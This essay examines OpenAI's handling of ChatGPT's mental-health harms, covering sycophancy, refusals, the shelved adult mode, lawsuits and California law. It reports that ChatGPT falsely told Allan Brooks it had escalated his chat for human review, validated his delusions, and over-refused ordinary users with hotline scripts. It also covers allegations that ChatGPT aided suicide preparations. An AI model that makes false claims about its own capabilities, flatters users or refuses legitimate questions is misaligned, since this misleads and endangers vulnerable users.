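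Clinicians disagreed more about Altman's promise to make GPT-5 more like GPT-4o than about GPT-5 itself. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who directs a lab at Stanford, told the Times that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the person's symptoms, but missed harmful patterns over a longer conversation. A psychologist interviewed for Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is becoming more human again* worried about the return to a more human manner. GPT-4o had also given users plenty of the constant validation that clinicians considered risky for people prone to delusions.

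Altman qualified his announcement the next day. "We are not loosening any policies related to mental health," he wrote, as quoted by Futurism. He also said OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis "very differently from users who are not", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*.

The two posts are compatible if OpenAI relaxes the limits only for people who are not in a crisis. To do that, it would have to identify the people who are. Even the fairly good hypothetical detector described earlier would miss 120,000 of them a week, and they would all get the relaxed version.

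### The plan for erotica

OpenAI had been arguing internally about sexual content for years. In 2021, one of its customers ran a text-based role-playing game on its models, and an analysis found that more than 30 percent of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". Some involved children or violent abductions. Another customer, Replika, sold AI companions that many users fell in love with. According to Adler, OpenAI banned erotic uses that year mainly because users formed intense attachments that it had no tools to manage safely. Hill and Valentino-DeVries described the same debate, in which some employees argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted.

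The company later moved towards a looser rule. In May 2024 it wrote that it was exploring whether it could "responsibly" allow such material in age-appropriate contexts, Michigan Public (2024) reported. In February 2025 it changed the Model Spec to allow written erotica in some contexts, as part of a move away from what it called "AI paternalism", according to Nolan. Altman sounded doubtful that August. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes an interview in which he said he was proud that the company had resisted short-term temptations such as a "sex bot avatar".

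After the October post, Altman compared the plan to the rules for R-rated films and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". The investor Mark Cuban doubted that the company could keep children out. He also worried that erotica might psychologically damage young adults, since nobody knew how addictive chatbots could be.

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), published on the day of Altman's post, introduced the eight members of the company's well-being council. OpenAI told the Times that it would consult them about how erotica might affect users. In January 2026, the month of Altman's exchange with Musk, the members unanimously opposed the erotica plan. They argued that it could make users unhealthily dependent and that minors would find a way to access the erotica. One warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

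The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarized a story first reported by the Wall Street Journal. According to the Journal, OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead with the mode. The council only advises, but consulting experts after deciding is a weak safeguard.

The Journal also reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team, soon after she raised concerns about the plan. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and followed an allegation of discrimination, which she called "absolutely false", according to TechRadar.

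By then, Altman's December date for launching adult mode had slipped to the first quarter of 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that OpenAI had narrowed the feature to text, without explicit images, audio or video. OpenAI postponed the launch again in early March. It said it still believed in treating adults like adults but that "getting the experience right will take more time", as quoted by Futurism. Errors in its age prediction system were one obstacle.

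On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding anything, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). It would have been sensible to plan this research before announcing a launch date.

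Some of the pressure was ethical. A former senior employee told the Financial Times that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family" and that the issue had contributed to their decision to leave, Business Today (2026) reported. Investors worried about OpenAI's reputation and saw limited commercial benefit. Trouble at Musk's company may also have contributed to the pressure, since Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) connected investors' fears to Grok. The plan still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

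### What Musk had complained about

Musk's best-known complaints that ChatGPT was too restrictive were political. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT was released, he posted that training AI to be "woke" was dangerous. In an April 2023 Fox News interview, he accused OpenAI of training its chatbot to be politically correct and said he would build a truth-seeking alternative.

Those complaints were about politics and culture, not about how ChatGPT answers people who are suicidal or delusional. Someone can consistently want a chatbot to be blunter about politics and to stop agreeing with a delusional user that his mother is poisoning him. Both complaints are that a chatbot tells people what they want to hear, or what its makers want them to hear, instead of the truth.

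Altman could have made a better case that Musk was inconsistent by pointing to Musk's products. In 2025, xAI gave Grok a "companion mode", with characters including a highly sexualized anime persona called Ani. Musk's company was encouraging emotional attachment to chatbots more openly than OpenAI was, which matters if such attachment is dangerous for fragile users.

### Four settings

Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that OpenAI had "turned a dial" that increased use and put some people at risk. A single dial makes the trade-off look simpler and less avoidable than it was, because people in 2025 were complaining about at least four settings. Complaints from both sides show a trade-off only when they are about the same setting and either the same users or users OpenAI can't tell apart.

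| Setting | Who found ChatGPT too restrictive or cold | Who found it too permissive or intimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Hardly anyone in public | Ordinary users in April 2025, and the families who sued |
| Refusals and routing | Subscribers in September 2025 | The families who sued, and Hawley |
| Adult content | Some adult users | OpenAI's advisers, some staff, investors and child safety groups |
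| Warmth | People attached to GPT-4o | The families who sued, and some clinicians |

Reducing flattery would have helped almost everyone. Someone with delusions needs a chatbot that doesn't endorse them, and someone planning a soggy cereal cafe needs to hear that the idea won't sell. Some users enjoy flattery, as the HH test showed, so OpenAI may lose some daily use by removing it. But that is a trade-off between usage and honesty, and has little to do with protecting a fragile minority by making ChatGPT worse for everyone else.

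OpenAI's case is strongest on refusals. More than 99 percent of its weekly users show no explicit sign of suicidal planning or intent, and many of them have good reasons to discuss dark subjects. A novelist may be writing about a suicide, a nurse may need to know about overdoses, and someone whose brother has died may want to understand what happened. If ChatGPT evades their questions or keeps reciting hotline numbers, they don't get the help they came for, and they may feel they are being treated as patients. Each loss is usually small, but OpenAI's rules apply to hundreds of millions of people, so the total could be large. Courts and the press will tend to overlook these losses because people don't sue over an unhelpful answer about grief.

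Better design can still reduce the conflict. Vasan praised GPT-5 for giving specific advice where one might have expected a generic referral to a crisis line. Specific advice is both more helpful and less irritating. Safe completions, OpenAI's alternative to flat refusals, do something similar. OpenAI's retraining in October also reduced bad answers by teaching the model to respond better, rather than by making it refuse more subjects. The retraining might have had some downside for other users, but OpenAI's published results covered only people in distress, not needless interruptions for everyone else. A trade-off remains when a request could come from either a novelist or someone in danger and the model has no context to tell them apart.

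With adult content, OpenAI was at first trying to separate minors from adults. Better age checks would make that easier, with some loss of privacy. But they wouldn't address the council's other objection, that erotica could make adults dependent, or Adler's worry that volatile sexual exchanges could be dangerous for people who are already struggling. Adults who want erotica and wouldn't be harmed by it do lose something when OpenAI withholds it, but they can get it elsewhere, so they lose less than they would if OpenAI withheld medical or emotional support.

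The most difficult decision is how warm ChatGPT should be, because there are vulnerable people on both sides. The user who said GPT-4o had helped them through depression and the families who blame it for a death were both talking partly about its warmth. A colder chatbot might protect one lonely person from an unhealthy attachment but leave another with nobody to talk to. In January, Altman described a conflict between vulnerable users and everyone else who benefits from ChatGPT, which doesn't fit this case.

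OpenAI could have handled the switch much better. Platformer suggested giving people at least several months to move from one model to another, except where there was a risk of catastrophic harm. Users got no warning in August 2025, and only 15 days when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026. But longer notice also leaves people with a model that may be harming them. A gradual change, with help for the most attached users, would probably have been kinder than a sudden cut or a long delay.

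Making a chatbot kind without making it a substitute for people is harder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated mental health crises, but that it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. In OpenAI's own tests, emotional reliance was also the area where its default model got worse between October and December. The company's commercial interests are least helpful here, because a user who can't stay away counts towards a daily-use target as much as one who finds ChatGPT useful.

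## Does the difficulty excuse the failures?

The difficulty excuses some of ChatGPT's failures. Nobody knows how to make a chatbot notice every hint that a user is suicidal, or how to tell when alerting a relative will help. But OpenAI did not need to solve those problems to act on hundreds of flagged messages from one teenager, or to properly answer a man who told its support staff that ChatGPT had harmed him.

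### The case for Altman

Altman had made a fuller version of his argument in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), four months before he replied to Musk. He wrote that OpenAI's principles on those three subjects conflict, and that not everyone would agree with how the company resolved the conflict.

On privacy, Altman compared talking to an AI with talking to a doctor or lawyer, and said the law should protect both kinds of conversation equally. OpenAI was developing ways to keep chats private even from its own employees. Most users would want that privacy, but it makes it harder for anyone to step in when a user is in danger. Altman allowed for exceptions in which "threats to someone's life" might go to human reviewers, but he didn't make clear whether that included a threat to the user's own life.

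Altman's hardest example about freedom was fiction. He thought ChatGPT should not explain how to commit suicide by default, but should help an adult write a story that depicts one. For teenagers, he thought it should refuse to discuss suicide even in creative writing. The dilemma is real, because an honest novelist and someone using fiction as a disguise, as Adam Raine did, can send the same message. But it is narrower than it looks, since a story can depict a suicide without including usable instructions.

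Alerting other people has drawbacks too. Sophie Rottenberg hid how ill she was from her parents, her best friend and her therapist, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She may have confided in a chatbot partly because it could not tell anyone. If she had known that it would report her, she might have told nobody. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes instead that the chatbot kept Sophie from opening up to people. The chat log can't settle which explanation is right.

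Even a well-meant call for help can end badly. Alex Taylor's father phoned the police hoping they would take his son for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead.

A chatbot's refusal to talk about suicide could also lead to deaths. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* mentions a study, based on data from late 2021, in which 3 percent of the chatbot users interviewed said without prompting that the bot had stopped them from attempting suicide. This is weak evidence, because the data predates ChatGPT and relies on users' own accounts. But if even a small fraction of those users were right, a chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide would do some harm.

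Clinicians often disagree about what a good reply looks like, as OpenAI's own reviewers did. Other companies have the problem too. On the day of Altman's post, Michigan Public carried a report on a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Many of the stories involved ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, but some members had unsettling experiences with Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

These are good reasons to forgive OpenAI for choosing wrongly between two reasonable options, but much weaker ones when one option was clearly better. The best-documented case of that kind involves a man who survived.

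### What Steven Adler found in the Brooks conversations

Allan Brooks, a Canadian, sued OpenAI in November 2025 over delusions he says ChatGPT drew him into. In about three weeks, it convinced Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. He broke free of the delusions with help from Gemini.

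With Brooks's permission, Adler, the former head of product safety at OpenAI, read the whole conversation. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it was more than a million words long and took 300 hours. Over three weeks, that is about 14 hours a day. OpenAI could have picked out Brooks with a simple count of hours. Very few users can spend that long with a chatbot, so this would have raised far fewer false alarms than a search for worrying words.

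When Brooks realized what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and later that the conversation had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Both claims were false. ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether OpenAI's software had flagged a conversation. The claims were so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether it had added the ability. OpenAI told him it had not.

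This may be the most dangerous behavior in the log, because someone who thinks help is coming has less reason to look for it elsewhere. It also makes one of the lawsuits more believable. Joshua Enneking's family alleges that ChatGPT told him OpenAI would escalate imminent plans to the authorities. The Brooks log shows ChatGPT making false promises of the same kind, though it doesn't prove that allegation.

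Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's human support staff, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the chats. Adler found that the answers were mostly generic or irrelevant. One explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for Brooks. Nobody passed the case to the company's Trust & Safety team.

Adler then ran the transcript through a set of classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released publicly. According to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, they labeled more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent as affirming his "uniqueness". Adler concluded that "the concerning signs were there" if anyone at OpenAI had been using the company's own tools.

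The percentages would be more informative alongside figures for ordinary conversations. A chatbot helping somebody fix a spreadsheet probably agrees with them most of the time too, so a high score for agreement alone might flag many harmless chats. The uniqueness score is more informative, since few ordinary conversations call for telling the user they are special in nine messages out of ten. OpenAI could have measured how well these classifiers separated users like Brooks from everyone else, because it had the other users' conversations, which Adler lacked.

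OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress with help from mental health experts. The October 2025 test results support this. But better replies from ChatGPT would not have fixed the support desk, which OpenAI's statement did not address.

Adler told Nolan, "I don't think the issues here are intrinsic to AI," and his recommendations were fairly modest. He wanted OpenAI to use the safety tools it already had, nudge users to replace very long chats with new ones, and staff its support teams properly. According to Wilkins in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs*, he wanted those teams trained to handle experiences like Brooks's. He also thought companies should stop misleading users about what their AI can do. None of this requires a choice between vulnerable users and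 everyone else, except perhaps the nudge, which would mildly inconvenience someone using a long chat to write a novel.

### What psychiatrists said

OpenAI had some warning. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard wrote in 2023 that chatbots could trigger delusions in vulnerable people, according to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*. He later described a dramatic increase in reports from April 2025. His first article made a prediction without evidence that anyone had been harmed, so OpenAI could reasonably have given it limited weight at first, but it would still have been a good reason to test for the problem.

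By May 2025, Altman had said on a podcast that, for users on the edge of a psychotic break, "we haven't yet figured out how a ...", The Independent reported. This candid admission supports his claim that the problem is hard. But seven of the ten people whose deaths were public by 20 January 2026 died after May. Not all of them had delusions, and nobody can say how many a faster response would have saved. Still, OpenAI kept GPT-4o as the default until August, and not knowing how to warn its most fragile users gave it all the more reason to make the product less risky for them.

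Allen Frances, who led the work on the fourth edition of American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, was much harsher. In Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025), he accused the company of releasing ChatGPT in 2022 without the testing needed to show it was safe for wide use. He welcomed OpenAI's promises to reduce sycophancy and improve crisis detection, but he did not trust Altman to keep them and thought only bad publicity and lawsuits would make the company act.

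The headline goes further than OpenAI did. The company had admitted that an update was too agreeable and that its model sometimes failed to recognize delusions or emotional dependency, but not that it had caused psychiatric harm. Frances's prediction about pressure has proved more accurate. OpenAI launched parental controls and its retrained default model within six weeks of the Raines' lawsuit. But the clinicians had contributed over several months, so some of the work began before the suit, which may only have sped it up.

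An earlier article in the series, Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), blamed harmful incidents partly on the lack of mental health professionals in chatbot development. "Iatrogenic" harm is harm caused by treatment. By October 2025, OpenAI could say that more than 170 clinicians had helped with its update. That is a good answer about the new model, but ChatGPT had already been public for nearly three years.

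Some clinicians doubt that better replies are enough. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, thinks people should not rely on chatbots for emotional support at all because, he told Columbia Magazine, the technology "cannot be trusted to be accurate or helpful in that way". He may be right, but people already do, and OpenAI has to decide how ChatGPT should answer them.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need a trained human who can assess the risk and get them into care. In her view, chatbots do not make that connection. Rottenberg's case supports her, because ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line but it is unclear whether Rottenberg ever contacted it. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* quotes Moore, whose team studied chat logs from people harmed by chatbots,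 as saying similarly that the systems lack ways to "tap the brakes" on a spiraling conversation.

OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognize signs of risk, including indirect ones, and to direct people to help. In tests, OpenAI's models often missed the indirect signs. Adler, quoted by Raicu, had warned about relying on companies for such information because they are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company".

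### Which standard applies?

Whether a failure is excusable depends on what people were entitled to expect from ChatGPT. California law sets different duties for therapists, manufacturers and operators of companion chatbots, and ChatGPT resembles each in some respects.

Altman himself drew the comparison with doctors and lawyers. A therapist in California must keep a patient's secrets, but may reveal them if the patient is dangerous and doing so is necessary to prevent harm. If a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, the therapist must take reasonable steps to protect that person, a duty that goes back to the *Tarasoff* decision of 1976. The therapist has more discretion with a suicidal patient. In 1978, a state appeals court declined to require therapists to warn a suicidal patient's relatives, though it said they could be liable for failing to take other reasonable precautions.

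A human therapist who had heard what Rottenberg told "Harry" would not necessarily have had to call her parents, but would have had to assess the danger and respond sensibly, such as by agreeing on a safety plan, seeing her more often or arranging a hospital stay. ChatGPT could do very little of that.

OpenAI can reply that ChatGPT isn't a therapist. The best precedent for that argument is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the parents of a young man who killed himself sued the pastors who had counseled him. The California Supreme Court ruled that counselors who are not therapists have no legal duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional. The court worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering counseling, much as Altman worries that guardrails can keep ChatGPT from being useful.

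However, *Nally* was about people who allegedly did too little, while the worst allegations against OpenAI are about things ChatGPT did, such as discouraging Adam Raine from telling his family. A pastor who helped a teenager write a suicide note could hardly rely on *Nally*. It is also somewhat lopsided to ask for a doctor's confidentiality without a doctor's responsibilities, even if the confidentiality would mainly benefit users.

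The families who sued prefer to treat ChatGPT as a product. Under one of California's tests for defective design, an injured person must first show that the design caused the harm. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A jury can consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for users.

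This legal test is close to Altman's defense, except that it puts the burden of proof on the company. Altman's statement that "It is genuinely hard" matters under the test if it means that no safer design was feasible, or that a safer one would have made ChatGPT much worse for others. OpenAI would have trouble showing that about sycophancy, but would have a stronger case about discussing suicide with adults. Courts had not settled whether a chatbot's words count as a product, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI proceed where they concerned the app's design.

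A manufacturer must also warn people about dangers it knows of or could have discovered. Altman's remark that a warning might not get through to someone close to psychosis is only a partial answer, because users could read one before they became ill, and their families could read it too. At almost no cost, OpenAI could have posted a plain notice that long, intense conversations had preceded breakdowns in some users.

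California also had a new law written for chatbots. Its companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, less than three weeks before Altman's post. It requires operators to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
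- publish details of that protocol on their website
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

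SB 243 probably covers ChatGPT, although no court had decided the question by 20 January. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. ChatGPT remembers users, and OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week seem strongly attached to it. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, but people use ChatGPT for much more. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot is capable of, any argument by OpenAI that it built an assistant, not a companion, looks weak. That argument might work better in New York, where a similar law in force since November 2025 covers systems "designed to" simulate a human-like relationship.

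ChatGPT already met SB 243's most important requirement in January, because it referred suicidal users to crisis lines. It is less clear whether its break reminders complied, since OpenAI had not committed to a fixed interval. But complying with the law would be little evidence that OpenAI had done enough. The law does not require anyone to read a flagged chat or alert a relative, and it has no rules about delusions. It also took effect after all ten deaths that were public by then, so the families have to rely mainly on older law.

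AB 316, another California law that took effect the same day, bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, or argue that they could not have foreseen it.

For teenagers, the standard should be higher than any of these. *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (Vaishnavi J, 2025), a commentary by a youth-safety consultant, treats protecting teenagers as a condition of doing business. Altman largely accepted this in September 2025, when he put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. So he can't use the conflict between those principles to excuse failures involving minors, unless OpenAI could not reasonably have known the user's age.

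### Altman and Laura Reiley, October 2026

Altman returned to the argument in an interview with Vanity Fair nine months after his exchange with Musk. The magazine's editor, Mark Guiducci, asked whether he knew who Laura Reiley was, and Altman did not. As Guiducci began to explain how her daughter had died, an OpenAI publicist interrupted to say there were two minutes left and she would "like to move on", according to TMZ's *Sam Altman Confronted About ChatGPT Helping 29-Year-Old Woman Edit Her Suicide Notes* (2026).

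Altman answered anyway, calling these "some of the hardest questions" anyone developing the technology faces. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Publicist Tells Journalist to 'Move On' When Sam Altman Is Asked* (2026) also reported this remark. He said OpenAI tried to rely on expert opinion, "but experts also aren't sure what to do." He also said the company should not give researchers people's private chats from their hardest moments unless those people consent.

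Reiley replied in an essay for the magazine on 9 October. "It's the wrong answer," she wrote, as quoted in Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. She called the claim about experts "either disingenuous or misinformed", because researchers had been loudly asking for data on how people use chatbots. She wanted OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. According to TMZ's *Sam Altman Ripped By Suicide Victim's Mother* (2026), she wrote that she would gladly hand over Sophie's if it could help show what moves someone from vague suicidal thoughts to carrying out a plan.

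Altman was right that experts are unsure about many things, including when to challenge a delusion and how firmly. But ChatGPT helped Rottenberg edit her suicide note, and it is hard to imagine an expert recommending that. Uncertainty is also a poor excuse when OpenAI withholds data that could reduce it.

Altman's privacy argument was persuasive for living users but weaker for dead ones. People who confide in ChatGPT can reasonably expect that strangers won't read what they wrote, even after they die. But American medical privacy rules, which don't generally apply to consumer chatbots, allow the person handling a dead patient's affairs to authorize the release of records. Under certain conditions, the rules also let hospitals share dead patients' records for research without anyone's authorization. Altman's rule was stricter than the one for doctors, whose confidentiality he had held up as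 the model.

Reiley found it "a little rich" for Altman to take a moral stand on privacy when technology companies make money from personal information. His position is somewhat inconsistent, but profiting from that information doesn't make it right to release a suicidal person's chats. Her argument about research is much better.

Her proposal would not be enough by itself, because researchers would also need chats from similar users who are still alive, and those users would have to agree. OpenAI could ask all users whether they would donate their chats to research if they died, and whether they would share them now. It could also let approved researchers run classifiers on chats within its own systems, without taking any transcripts away. Families with access to the logs don't have to wait for OpenAI. Reiley had already shared nearly 1,800 pages with NPR.

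Reiley also uploaded the manuscript of her forthcoming book about Sophie to ChatGPT and asked it to judge its own conduct. It answered that ChatGPT had done wrong and that an apology was warranted, but that its failures did not prove it had caused Sophie's death. This answer is almost worthless as evidence, because ChatGPT tends to agree with its users and had just received a grieving mother's account of what happened.

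OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, expressed sympathy for the family and said the company was still strengthening its safeguards with clinicians. He added that ChatGPT "isn't a substitute for professional mental health care".

### Which failures the difficulty explains

A failure is easier to excuse if avoiding it would have hurt other users, or if nobody knew how to avoid it at the time. Some of the failures below are allegations that OpenAI disputes.

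| Failure | Does the difficulty explain it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hints scattered over a long chat | Mostly | Most models tested in late 2026 still missed them, and professionals miss warning signs too |
| Misjudging how firmly to challenge a delusion | Mostly | Clinicians disagree |
| Not calling the police about suicidal adults | Yes | Many alarms would be false, and a police visit can itself be dangerous |
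| Having no trusted contact feature for adults in January 2026 | Partly | Alerts need human reviewers, but users would have consented to them |
| Telling Brooks that OpenAI would review his chat | Partly | Models are hard to keep from making false statements, but OpenAI could have tested for this one |
| Releasing a flattering update without a test for sycophancy | No | A cheap test already existed |
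| Giving Brooks generic answers from support staff | No | This required trained people, not better AI |
| Helping Adam Raine prepare for suicide, as his parents allege | No | No other user benefits from such help |
| Not acting on 377 flagged messages, as his parents allege | No | Repeated flags remove most of the doubt about a false alarm |

The trusted contact feature is the hardest case to judge. OpenAI took about eight months to release it, which isn't long for a system that has to work in an emergency. Its small review team was also reportedly struggling with a backlog already. But by the end of September 2025, OpenAI had reviewers alerting the parents of teenagers, so it had already solved much of the problem. Adults who wanted the same protection would have chosen to give up their own privacy, which removes the conflict Altman described.

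ChatGPT's false claim to Brooks that staff would review his chat is more serious than "partly" may suggest. OpenAI could not have eliminated every false statement in 2025, but it knew what ChatGPT could report. It could have trained the model to answer correctly when users asked whether it could report a chat, and to add that a user who needed help should contact a person.
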